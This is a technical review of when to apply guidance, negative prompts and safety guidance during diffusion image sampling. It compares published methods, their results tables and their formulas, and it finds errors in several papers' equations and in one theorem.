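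Image models work with thousands of dimensions and still lose variety under guidance. A likely reason is that this theory treats each class as a single bell curve, with no subtypes to lose, while a real class such as "castle" contains many. Strong guidance at high noise may favour the subtypes that are easiest to tell apart from other classes. This would fit Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' observation that such guidance leads towards a handful of "template images" for each prompt.

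The theory does not determine where the interval should go. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues suggest stopping guidance before the class is settled, but in the ImageNet experiments guidance worked better when it started after the highest noise levels. A practical compromise is to measure the difference between the two predictions, which rises, peaks and then falls during generation. They switched guidance on when this difference first exceeded its average and off at its peak. On EDM2-S, this gave an FID of 1.70 after only a few trial runs, almost as good as the 1.69 from a full search.

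### Guiding a model away from its own weaker predictions

Other kinds of guidance can work well at high noise. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself*, add a second output partway through the network during training. Its predictions are worse than the final ones, and their method, internal guidance, exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{guided}=\text{middle}+w\,(\text{final}-\text{middle})$$

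Both predictions use the same class label. The difference between them therefore mostly reflects quality, where the difference in CFG reflects the class. A small transformer trained on ImageNet gave these results:

| Weight | Time range with internal guidance | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 30.60 |
| 1.9 (best constant weight) | 1 to 0 | 17.38 |
| 2.3 | 1 to 0 | 18.53 |
| 2.3 | 1 to 0.3 | 16.19 |
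| 2.3 | 0.7 to 0.3 | 18.23 |
| 2.3 | 0.7 to 0 | 20.69 |

Switching internal guidance off at low noise helped, but also switching it off at high noise lost most of the gain. The model had trained only briefly and made poor images without guidance, so the best noise range could differ for a stronger model.

AutoGuidance, an earlier method, uses a separate weaker model for the comparison. *Semantic Detour Flow* used a version of its own model saved early in training as the weaker one. AutoGuidance alone gave an FID of 1.81, compared with 2.27 for CFG, and the two together gave 1.43. Variety within a class was about the same with AutoGuidance as without guidance (0.479 against 0.466).

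These results suggest that the direction of the push matters more than the noise level alone. Pushing towards the typical member of a class at high noise reduces variety, but pushing away from poor predictions doesn't have to. Neither method replaces CFG when the aim is control, because they aren't designed to strengthen the prompt's influence.

### Strong guidance near the end

At low noise, guidance can cause a different problem if the steps are large. Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, analyses a simplified case in which one feature has the same value in every image of a class but varies between classes. Suppose one step multiplies the noise level by $r$. The exact guided process would multiply the feature's distance from its correct value by about $r^w$, but an ordinary sampling step multiplies it by

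$$1-w(1-r)$$

With a weight of 7.5 and a step that halves the noise, the exact factor is 0.006 and the ordinary step's factor is −2.75. The feature jumps past the correct value and lands almost three times as far away on the other side. To avoid overshooting at this weight, each step can lower the noise by at most 13%, so going from $\sigma = 80$ to $\sigma = 0.002$ takes at least 74 steps. Some of the oversaturation that people blame on strong guidance may therefore come from taking too few steps.

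Zhang's remedy changes one coefficient in the sampler and needs no extra runs of the network:

$$x'=D_{\text{with}}+r\,(x-D_{\text{with}})+(r^{w}-r)(D_{\text{without}}-D_{\text{with}})$$

Ordinary guidance uses $(w-1)(r-1)$ where Zhang's remedy uses $r^w-r$. The remedy lowered FID in all nine settings tested on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A guidance interval still had the best FID in some settings, but in the hardest tests, switching guidance off near the end reduced class accuracy much more than the remedy did. The finding that guidance is largely unnecessary at low noise may therefore not extend to strong guidance with few steps.

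### Learning the weights

An interval needs three settings: a weight and two noise levels. Chen and colleagues instead learn a separate weight for every step by minimising

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x)]+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of guided images for a prompt or class $y$, and $p$ is the distribution of the original data. The first term rewards images that match $y$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises $q$ for differing from $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

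The method generates images with the current weights and estimates how a small change at each step would affect the two terms. It then adjusts the weights slightly and runs the sampler again to check that the objective improved. The diffusion model itself does not change. For each method, the table gives the setting with the lowest FID on 10,000 images:

| Model and schedule | FID | Right class | Precision | Recall |
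|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, constant | 5.79 | 84.9% | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| DiT-XL/2, interval | 5.33 | 85.2% | 0.805 | 0.715 |
| DiT-XL/2, learned | 5.29 | 85.7% | 0.828 | 0.691 |
| EDM2-S, constant | 5.27 | 88.6% | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| EDM2-S, interval | 4.81 | 89.6% | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| EDM2-S, learned | 4.83 | 90.1% | 0.797 | 0.743 |

The interval beat the best constant weight on every measure for both models, so better timing can improve control and variety together. Learning every weight raised class accuracy by only about half a percentage point over the interval and slightly lowered recall. The learned schedules were more useful for showing what goes wrong. In some images, strong early guidance created an incorrect structure that later steps kept, and the learned schedule avoided this by starting with weaker guidance.

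Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, let the weight depend on the prompt and the half-finished image as well as the time. A small network chooses the weight at each step. It learns by trying to make partly denoised images indistinguishable from real images with the same amount of noise, and it also receives a reward for matching the prompt according to CLIP. The resulting weights varied greatly between prompts. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the larger of two text-to-image models scored as follows:

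| Guidance | FID | CLIP match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 0.279 |
| Constant weight of 8.5 | 31.1 | 0.3063 |
| Weight of 16 from $t = 0.9$ to $0.1$ | 24.95 | 0.3042 |
| Learned | 31.7 | 0.3068 |

The learned schedule matched the prompts best, but its lead over a constant weight was tiny, and CLIP was part of its training. It also scored slightly better than the interval on measures of human preference. The interval kept 92% of constant guidance's improvement in prompt matching, with an FID barely above that of unguided images. The interval looks like the better choice for most uses, especially since the learned schedule must be retrained for every diffusion model.

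Intervals do not always help text-to-image models this much. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues tested three models and found that FID changed by 0.2 or less, and one model did better with full guidance. Part of the gap may arise because Pokle and colleagues tuned the interval extensively but left the constant-guidance baseline at its customary weight, which is higher than is best for FID.

### Giving the model the prompt in parts

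The prompt's content can also change during generation. Long captions often lead to mistakes such as giving one object's colour to another. In *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with DiT-ST, a system that emphasises objects first, then the relations between them, and finally attributes such as colour and ripeness. A language model splits the caption into short sentences of these three kinds, and DiT-ST injects each kind at a different stage.

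To choose when to add attributes, the system tracks how much the attention weights $A$ change between consecutive steps:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{\|A_t-A_{t-1}\|}{\|A_{t-1}\|}$$

It averages this over many images and adds the attributes once the change falls below a threshold. It adds relations earlier, at a bend in the curve of signal-to-noise ratio over time. The noise schedule largely determines that curve, so the bend is weak evidence about when a model arranges objects. Zhang and colleagues use one set of times for all prompts because finding the best times for each image would take too much computation.

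The medium-sized version of DiT-ST scored 0.69 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. This is 11.3% higher than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score. On 5,000 COCO captions, its FID was 22.11 and its CLIP score 34.09, competitive with the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. But DiT-ST also rewrites the captions and changes how the model encodes them, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the timing. The full caption also remains part of the text input, so the staging changes the emphasis without hiding the later details.

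Other measurements support only part of this order. Yu and Lu found signs of spatial relations in the network's activations within the first few steps, which is consistent with adding relations early. But in Sammani and colleagues' prompt-switching experiments, colour was among the first properties to settle and accessories among the last. Treating all attributes as late details could therefore introduce some colours after they have settled. Scheduling colours separately from small objects would fit those measurements better.

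## When negative prompts work

A negative prompt has to cancel an object that may not have formed yet, at an unspecified place in the picture, whereas guidance strengthens something the prompt already describes. Ban and colleagues studied when negative prompts work in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps, using attention maps to see which parts of the picture respond to a word.

In one example, the positive prompt described a woman with glasses, and the area around her head responded to "glasses" within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt instead, the response did not reach her head until the eighth step. In the negative run, nothing ties "glasses" to a particular spot until a face starts to appear.

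### Waiting for something to cancel

Ban and colleagues timed this delay across ten prompt pairs. They divided the attention to the negative word by the attention to a related word in the positive prompt, such as "glasses" by "woman", and averaged the ratio over ten random seeds. For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked around step 5 and then fell, which they attribute to the object disappearing from the picture. For adjectives such as "ugly", it started below 1 and levelled off around step 10, because an adjective like "rusty" has nothing to act on until the picture contains a coin. On the model's standard schedule, step 5 starts at a noise level of about 6 and step 10 at about 3.

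The ratio adds up attention over the whole picture, so it cannot show whether the attention is in the right place. It also rises if attention to "woman" falls. It supports the claim that adjectives act later than nouns more strongly than it supports the exact step numbers.

The guidance formula shows what cancelling an object requires. It can be rearranged as

$$\text{guided} = w\,\text{positive} - (w-1)\,\text{negative}$$

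Suppose that at some location the positive run predicts an amount $a$ of the unwanted object and the negative run predicts $b$. The guided prediction then contains $wa-(w-1)b$. With a weight $w$ of 7.5, this is zero when $b$ is about $1.15a$, so to cancel the object, the negative run has to predict it slightly more strongly than the positive run, and in the same place. Ban and colleagues call this cancellation neutralisation. In their examples, a potted plant disappeared when the negative prompt's attention reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7, and another remained when attention reached it only at step 8.

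The same arithmetic explains why negative prompts often fail to remove an object that the positive prompt also mentions. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 failing to remove a pink elephant with a negative prompt. The positive prompt said the elephant "cannot be seen anywhere". These models handle negation badly, so both runs probably predicted an elephant about equally strongly. When $b=a$, the formula gives $a$, so the elephant stays at every step.

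### Early negative prompts that backfire

A negative prompt that stops too soon can produce the object it names. In one example, Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three steps, and the finished picture contained glasses. Without a negative prompt, the same starting noise produced a picture with no glasses. They call this reverse activation and illustrate it with two pictures.

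Their explanation combines an inducing effect and a momentum effect. If the negative prompt is "tower" and the half-finished picture shows only plain sky, subtracting a tower leaves a tower-shaped gap. The inducing effect is that this gap makes the positive run more likely to predict a tower there. While the negative prompt is on, its subtraction outweighs this tendency. After the negative prompt is turned off, the momentum effect keeps the predictions going in the same direction for a while, and the tower forms.

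To test the inducing effect, Ban and colleagues measured the component of the positive run's noise prediction that lies along the negative run's prediction. They compared runs with and without the negative prompt in use, for five prompt pairs with ten seeds each. The component was larger when the negative prompt was in use. Fifty pairs of runs are enough to show a shift in this average. One weakness of the measure is that the positive and negative runs estimate the noise in the same picture, so their predictions are nearly parallel whatever the prompts are. Subtracting the empty prompt's prediction first would isolate the part due to the negative prompt.

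The evidence for momentum is that noise predictions at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% (100% means the same direction). With a deterministic sampler, the prediction changes between steps by

$$\hat\varepsilon' - \hat\varepsilon = \frac{D-D'}{\sigma'}$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the old and new clean estimates. A similarity of 99.5% means a change about a tenth as large as the prediction itself. At $\sigma' = 5$, the clean estimate could therefore move by half the standard deviation of the compressed image in a single step. High similarity is what any diffusion model would show at high noise, and it says little about whether a half-formed tower persists.

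Reverse activation also cannot happen in the two-cluster example with exact predictions and a deterministic sampler. Paths on a line never cross, so a push away from a cluster can only move the end point further from it. The effect needs either something that a single dimension lacks, such as a gap with a recognisable shape, or errors in the network's predictions. The five prompt pairs make the explanation plausible, but they don't test whether the induced component produces the object after the negative prompt stops, or show how often this happens. A better test would use a negative prompt for the first three steps on several hundred prompts and compare how often the object appears with and without it.

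### The removal window

The evidence on when to remove an object is stronger. Ban and colleagues varied the step at which the negative prompt starts and counted how many consecutive steps it needs to remove the object. In one case, it needed about ten steps when it started at step 1 and about four when it started at step 6. Either way, the prompt had to stay on until step 9 or 10, so the first five steps contributed almost nothing. Starting after about step 11 failed however long the prompt stayed on.

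Step 11 starts at a noise level of about 2.6, close to the level of 2.3 after which Tinaz and colleagues could no longer move objects by editing the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This timing also fits the prompt-switching experiments, in which dropping a concept stopped working earlier than adding one.

Ban and colleagues then compared a negative prompt at every step with one used only from step 5 to step 15. They took 1,000 prompts from each of six caption collections and ran each with five seeds. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, named the objects in the original pictures, and the researchers regenerated the pictures with one of these objects as the negative prompt. GPT-4V and human raters judged the results:

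| Judge | Object removed, every step | Object removed, steps 5–15 | Second rate relative to first | Steps 5–15 closer to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 85% | 83% |
| Human raters | 80.4% | 65.1% | 81% | 88% |

The paper's caption assigns the two removal columns the other way round, which would make the shorter window better at removing objects as well. This must be a mistake, because the text defines the relative rate as the window's success rate divided by that of the always-on prompt. Dividing 54.16 by 63.46 gives the reported 85%, while the reverse would give 117%. The text also says that the window fails in fewer than 20% of the cases where the always-on prompt succeeds.

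The window thus removes the object less often but preserves the rest of the picture better. The last column is the share of comparisons that the window won, so 50% would mean no difference. Part of that advantage is automatic, because 11 steps of negative prompting change a picture less than 30 do, and a failed removal leaves the picture close to the original. Comparing only the pictures in which both methods removed the object would show how much the timing itself protects the background. The window is a sensible default for a user who can check the result and try again. If a missed object would be a serious problem, the always-on prompt is safer, though it still failed about 20% of the time according to human raters and about 37% according to GPT-4V.

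### Letting the strength adapt

A fixed window treats every picture alike, although objects form at different times. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, derive a strength that follows the picture instead. They want the model's usual distribution with the unwanted images taken out, which is proportional to

$$p(x)\,\big(1-P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)\big)$$

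Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives a rule for every step:

$$\text{guided}=D-\lambda\,\frac{P}{1-P}\,\big(D_{\text{unwanted}}-D\big)$$

$P$ is the current probability that the unwanted thing is forming, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. An ordinary negative prompt uses a constant in place of $P/(1-P)$.

The two-cluster example shows why this matters. Suppose the right-hand cluster at 20 is unwanted and a noisy point is at $x=20$. With both constants set to 1, the push away from the unwanted cluster is:

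| Noise level | Probability of unwanted cluster | Constant strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62% | 15 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.8 | 35 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.014 | 40 |

The constant version weakens just as the unwanted outcome becomes certain. But it keeps pushing hard on a point already in the wanted cluster, which needs no correction. The adaptive version gives exactly the prediction for the left-hand cluster at every noise level.

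In a real model, $P$ has to be estimated. Koulischer and colleagues keep a running log-odds, much like the one used earlier to time details in Stable Diffusion 1.5, except that this one compares predictions with and without the unwanted concept. The estimate starts at a low prior probability, so the push is weak at first and grows only if the concept seems to be forming. They tested the method by removing single classes from CIFAR-10. For all four classes they report, it preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than constant negative prompting at high removal rates.

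Their test on Stable Diffusion 2 was much smaller, with five prompts that tend to produce unrequested objects, such as the egg in an English breakfast. The strength peaked at different steps depending on the prompt and the run. With an unrelated negative prompt, such as a city skyline, the strength dropped to zero and the breakfast didn't change, while a constant strength altered a tea cup. They did not use an object detector to check how reliably the eggs disappeared.

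The probability is harder to estimate for open-ended text because, as Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Removal Guidance*, "everything except nudity" is not a coherent class that a model can compare with nudity. The factor $P/(1-P)$ also rises steeply near certainty, from 49 at a probability of 98% to 99 at 99%, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double the push. Practical versions therefore have to cap the factor.

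Choi and colleagues replace the probability with a score built from squared distances between noise predictions:

$$\|\hat\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\hat\varepsilon_{\text{empty}}\|^2-\|\hat\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\hat\varepsilon_{\text{unwanted}}\|^2$$

The score is high when the prediction for the prompt is close to the one for the unwanted concept and far from the one for the empty prompt. Their method adds the evidence from earlier steps to the current score. If the total exceeds a threshold, the method makes the smallest change that brings the total back down; otherwise it does nothing. In practice they multiply this change by a factor above 1, because the smallest change was not robust enough. They designed the method mainly for safety, and it lowered the success rate of prompts written to elicit nudity.

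Strength can also vary across the picture. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, put both prompts into one attention computation and flip the sign of the negative prompt's values:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+,K^-]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V^+\\-\alpha V^-\end{bmatrix}$$

A patch that looks like a wheel gives more weight to the negative word "wheel", so it receives a larger subtraction, while a patch of sky receives little. Users don't have to choose which steps to apply the negative prompt in, because the subtraction grows as the wheel forms. Guo and Du tested fast models on 200 difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels. Their method scored 0.42 for leaving out the unwanted part, or 0.55 at a stronger setting, compared with 0.30 for ordinary negative prompts in a model with the usual number of steps.

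Other systems change the negative prompt's wording or strictness during generation. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to identify what is emerging in the intermediate pictures, such as a cat, and adds each name to the negative prompt. *NEGATE* (2026), a method for video, sets a loose limit on unwanted content early and a strict one later, so that the basic structure can form first.

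In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) trained a language model to write a schedule of negative prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the schedule was nearly the same for every request, with terms such as "blurry" in the middle and late steps. For FLUX.1, the middle steps varied with the content, for example with "blurry faces" for portraits. This roughly agrees with adjectives taking effect late. But the benefit on FLUX.1 is doubtful, because the new pictures won 62% of comparisons under the AI judge used in training and only 35% under a separate model of human preferences.

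### Working inside the attention layers

In models that generate in a few steps, ordinary negative prompts can fail at any time. The positive and negative runs each jump most of the way to a finished picture, and the two pictures may have little in common. Subtracting one from the other leaves artefacts. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, move the subtraction from the final predictions to the outputs of the attention layers, $Z^+$ and $Z^-$:

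$$\tilde Z = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+-Z^-)$$

This can push the activations far outside their usual range, so Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) limits the result and mixes it with the original:

$$Z_{\text{NAG}}=\alpha\,\min\!\left(1,\ \tau\,\frac{\|Z^+\|_1}{\|\tilde Z\|_1}\right)\tilde Z+(1-\alpha)\,Z^+$$

The norm is the sum of absolute values at one location. With the default FLUX settings of $\tau=2.5$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the output can be at most 1.375 times as large as the original. The method needs no retraining and works in both U-Nets and transformers.

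Most of the measurements for NAG use the negative prompt "low resolution, blurry", so they concern quality and not the removal of objects. Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when NAG stops early. The scores come from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, and higher is better:

| Model | Steps | Without NAG | First 25% of steps | First 50% | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
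| FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 1.029 | 1.098 | 1.100 | 1.099 |
| PixArt-Σ | 25 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 1.013 | 1.024 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 25 | 0.791 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

In Stable Diffusion XL, the first quarter of the run brings 84% of NAG's gain. This need not conflict with the late effect of adjectives, because Ban and colleagues measured when a word starts to affect its target, while NAG's scores measure how much the picture improves overall. Steering at high noise can change much of the picture without targeting anything specific, which is useful for reducing general blurriness but risky when the aim is to delete one object and keep everything else.

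A direct test of object removal comes from Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 200 cases in which FLUX.1-dev tends to add something unrequested, such as a bathtub in a bathroom. Human raters then selected the pictures that lacked the object and still matched the prompt:

| Method | Selected by raters |
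|---|---|
| Ordinary negative prompt | 36% |
| NAG | 46% |
| Generate, then edit with Qwen-Image-Edit | 52% |
| Orthogonal negative guidance | 71% |

NAG improves on the ordinary negative prompt but still fails more than half the time. Removing the object afterwards with an editing model works slightly better. Ko and colleagues' own method subtracts only the part of the negative attention output that is perpendicular to the positive one. This keeps what the two prompts have in common, so the image still shows a recognizable bathroom.

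### The delay in transformer models

Nobody has yet repeated Ban and colleagues' timing measurements on a diffusion transformer. In the closest work, *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use negative prompts that describe physically impossible events with two video transformers, CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1-14B. They argue that negative prompts act late because the noise predictions for the positive and negative prompts hardly differ at the start, when the layout is forming.

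This argument is about the formula, not a measured delay, and it depends partly on the units. The difference in predicted noise equals the difference in clean estimates divided by $\sigma$. In the two-cluster example at $x=20$, the difference in predicted noise rises from 0.23 at $\sigma=80$ to 0.38 at $\sigma=40$, then falls to 0.24 at $\sigma=20$. The difference in clean estimates falls throughout, from 19 to 15 to 4.8.

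Instead of waiting, Hao and colleagues scale the difference to a fixed length, so that the push is equally strong from the first step. They also let the negative prompt develop its own separate video. Both changes made their videos more physically plausible. Preventing an impossible motion may require changing the whole scene, so an early, broad push does less harm there than when the goal is to remove an egg from a breakfast.

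Some of Ko and colleagues' examples support the mechanism behind the delay. Their negative branch normally uses the positive branch's image to locate things. When they gave it its own image, the guidance affected the wrong places and left distortions shaped like handbags and lampposts. So in FLUX.1, too, a negative prompt depends on the emerging image to affect the right places. Ko and colleagues also skip the first two of 28 steps, which is compatible with a short delay but doesn't establish one.

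Copying "steps 5 to 15" to a newer model would be a mistake even if the delay exists there. In Stable Diffusion 2, that window runs from a noise level of about 6 down to 1.5. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 28 steps and a shift of 3, step 5 starts at a noise level of about 18, and the range from 6 to 1.5 falls at roughly steps 10 to 20. The right noise range may also differ, because the newer model compresses its images differently. Repeating the start-step experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, with the noise level recorded at each start, would show whether there is a delay and where the window lies.

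## When safety guidance works

Safety guidance steers sampling away from nudity, violence and other unwanted content. The simplest form is a negative prompt that lists unsafe words. Methods that describe the unwanted content in words often start after a rough picture has formed, while methods that compare the picture with stored unsafe images start at the first step and stop early. Both kinds reduce unsafe images, so the best time to act seems to depend on whether the method uses words or stored images, and on how much of the picture must be preserved.

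### Letting a rough picture form first

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, developed a text-based method that later studies still use as a baseline. At each step, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) runs the network a third time, with a list of 20 unsafe terms such as "nudity" and "weapons" as the prompt. It then subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ inside the guidance formula:

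$$\text{guided}=\text{without}+w\,(\text{with}-\text{without}-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=m\,(\text{unsafe}-\text{without})$$

All of these are noise predictions. The multiplier $m$ has its own value for each number in the compressed image:

$$m=\begin{cases}\min(1,\ s\,|\text{with}-\text{unsafe}|) & \text{if } \text{with}-\text{unsafe}<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The original paper prints "max" instead of "min", which must be a mistake because its text describes a cap at 1. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) uses "min" in the formula.

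This is meant to correct only the parts of the image that are heading towards the unsafe terms. In practice, $m$ is nearly an on/off switch, because with $s = 1{,}000$ a difference of 0.001 already gives full strength. Yu and Moon also object that the correction grows with the difference between the two predictions, so it is weakest where the prompt and the unsafe terms agree most, which is where it should be strongest.

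Two further settings control the timing. A warm-up period leaves out the safety term for the first few steps, so that the composition can form undisturbed. Momentum keeps a running average $\nu$ of past corrections and adds a share of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t=m\,(\text{unsafe}-\text{without})+s_m\nu_t,\qquad \nu_{t+1}=\beta_m\nu_t+(1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

The average starts building up during the warm-up. If the correction keeps pointing the same way, it approaches $1/(1-s_m)$ times its ordinary size, or double for $s_m = 0.5$. With the "strong" setting below, the correction is about 1.7 times its ordinary size when the warm-up ends, so momentum partly makes up for the late start.

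Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings. They tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The noise levels assume 50 steps on the model's standard schedule:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Noise level at start | $s$ | $\lambda$ | $s_m$ | Flagged images | FID on ordinary captions |
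|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | | | | | | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 3.3 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 6.8 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 14.6 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.8 |

Most of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, because the classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at about that rate. An ordinary negative prompt with the same unsafe terms left 18% of images flagged, about as many as the medium setting did.

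Settings that start guidance earlier have fewer flagged images, but they also apply it more strongly, so the table doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of strength. To preserve the picture, Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps before guidance starts, and never more than half the run. The weak setting can remove superficial blood splatters, while the medium one tends to turn nudity into a bikini and the stronger ones into something more like a dress.

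At the maximum setting, $m$ is 1 almost everywhere, and apart from momentum the formula reduces to $\text{without}+w\,(\text{with}-\text{unsafe})$. An ordinary negative prompt uses the same formula but starts from "unsafe" instead of "without". This explains why the two often produce similar changes, and why the maximum setting no longer preserves much of the original picture.

### Pushing away from stored images

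A list of words may miss unwanted content that a set of pictures would capture. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the unwanted content with pictures, using 515 in its nudity tests. Its method, Safe Denoiser, follows the rule that Koulischer and colleagues derived for negative prompts. It pushes the clean estimate away from the estimate for unsafe images with strength $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the half-finished picture will turn out unsafe. Here the unsafe estimate is an average of the stored images, weighted by how likely each one is to produce the current noisy picture when noise is added. Computing $P/(1-P)$ would require a comparison with every safe training image, so the method replaces it with an adjustable constant times the average similarity to the stored images.

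The exact rule applies at every noise level, but Safe Denoiser acts only from $t = 1$ to $0.78$, the first 11 of 50 steps, where noise levels fall from 14.6 to about 4.7. Kim and colleagues found that using it near the end hurt image quality, because a blend of stored pictures adds unwanted structure while the network is producing fine detail. The early window is partly a way to limit the damage from a rough approximation, so it does not show that a better late correction would fail to remove nudity.

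Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, extend this work and try to explain when such a push is needed. Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) measures how far a picture $x$ is from the stored unsafe images $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and moves it in the direction that increases this distance fastest:

$$\nabla E(x)=\frac{2}{N b^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\|x-y_i\|^2/2b^2}\,(x-y_i)$$

The distance $E$ is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to compare two sets of samples. Each stored image pushes the picture directly away from itself. The push is strongest at distance $b$ and weakens at shorter and longer distances, falling to about 6% of its peak at $3b$. The method sets $b$ from the distances to nearby stored images, applies the push to the clean estimate and passes the corrected estimate to the sampler.

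This push is the same as Safe Denoiser's, up to a scaling factor. With a cutoff radius, it also approximates Shielded Diffusion, an earlier method that acts only when the clean estimate is within a set distance of a protected image.

Kim, Kim and Park tested SGF on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three sets of prompts designed to get past safety measures. An attack counts as successful if a nudity detector gives the image a score above 0.6. They combined the image-based methods with SLD or with SAFREE, which removes unsafe meanings from the prompt's text representation:

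| Method | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 |
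| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 |

On Ring-A-Bell, failures drop from 22 of the 79 prompts (27.8%) to 4 (5.1%). This is a clear gain over SAFREE alone, but the lead over Safe Denoiser is only six prompts. MMA-Diffusion is a more reliable comparison because it is larger, and there the best SAFREE combination still fails on 42% of prompts. Adding the guidance to SAFREE increases the time per image only slightly, by about 0.1 seconds on top of 4.2 seconds.

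SGF acted from $t = 1$ to $0.6$ in these runs, nearly twice as long as Safe Denoiser. Its lead could therefore come from the longer window as well as the different formula.

### Is earlier guidance provably better?

Kim, Kim and Park support early guidance with a theorem from control theory. It uses a safety margin $h$, which is positive for safe samples, negative for unsafe ones and zero on the boundary between them. Progress through generation is $s = 1-t$, so $s$ runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. The theorem makes two assumptions about samples near the boundary:

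- Guidance of strength $\beta$ raises the margin at a rate of at least $a\beta$, for some positive constant $a$.
- The model's own movement changes the margin, up or down, at a rate of at most $L|h|$.

For constant $L$, the theorem promises a margin of at least $\delta$ by time $s_c$ if

$$e^{L s_c}\,h_0+a\int_0^{s_c}e^{L(s_c-u)}\,\beta(u)\,du\ \ge\ \delta$$

where $h_0$ is the margin at the start. The factor $e^{L(s_c-u)}$ is the weight given to guidance at time $u$. With $L = 3$ and $s_c = 1$, this weight is about 20 at the start, 4.5 halfway and 1 at the end. The same amount of guidance therefore seems to count twenty times as much at the start as at the end. The conference poster, *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, puts it as "Earlier guidance is provably better."

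However, the proof supports this weighting only while the sample is unsafe. Under the two assumptions, the margin changes at a rate of at least $-L|h|+a\beta$. When $h$ is negative, $-L|h|$ equals $Lh$, as the proof requires. When $h$ is positive, $-L|h|$ equals $-Lh$, and the weight becomes $e^{-L(s_c-u)}$:

| Time of guidance | Weight while unsafe | Weight once safe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0.05 |
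| Halfway | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| End | 1 | 1 |

When the sample is on the safe side of the boundary, the model may pull it back towards the boundary. The benefit of an early push can then fade before sampling ends, so a later push has more effect. The proof uses the first weighting on both sides of the boundary, although the assumptions justify it on only one.

This gap makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose a sample starts slightly safe, at $h = 0.05$, with no guidance, and the model moves it towards the boundary at a rate of $3h$. Both assumptions can hold in this case. The left side of the condition is $0.05 \times 20 \approx 1$, so the theorem implies a final margin of about 1, but the actual margin shrinks to 0.0025.

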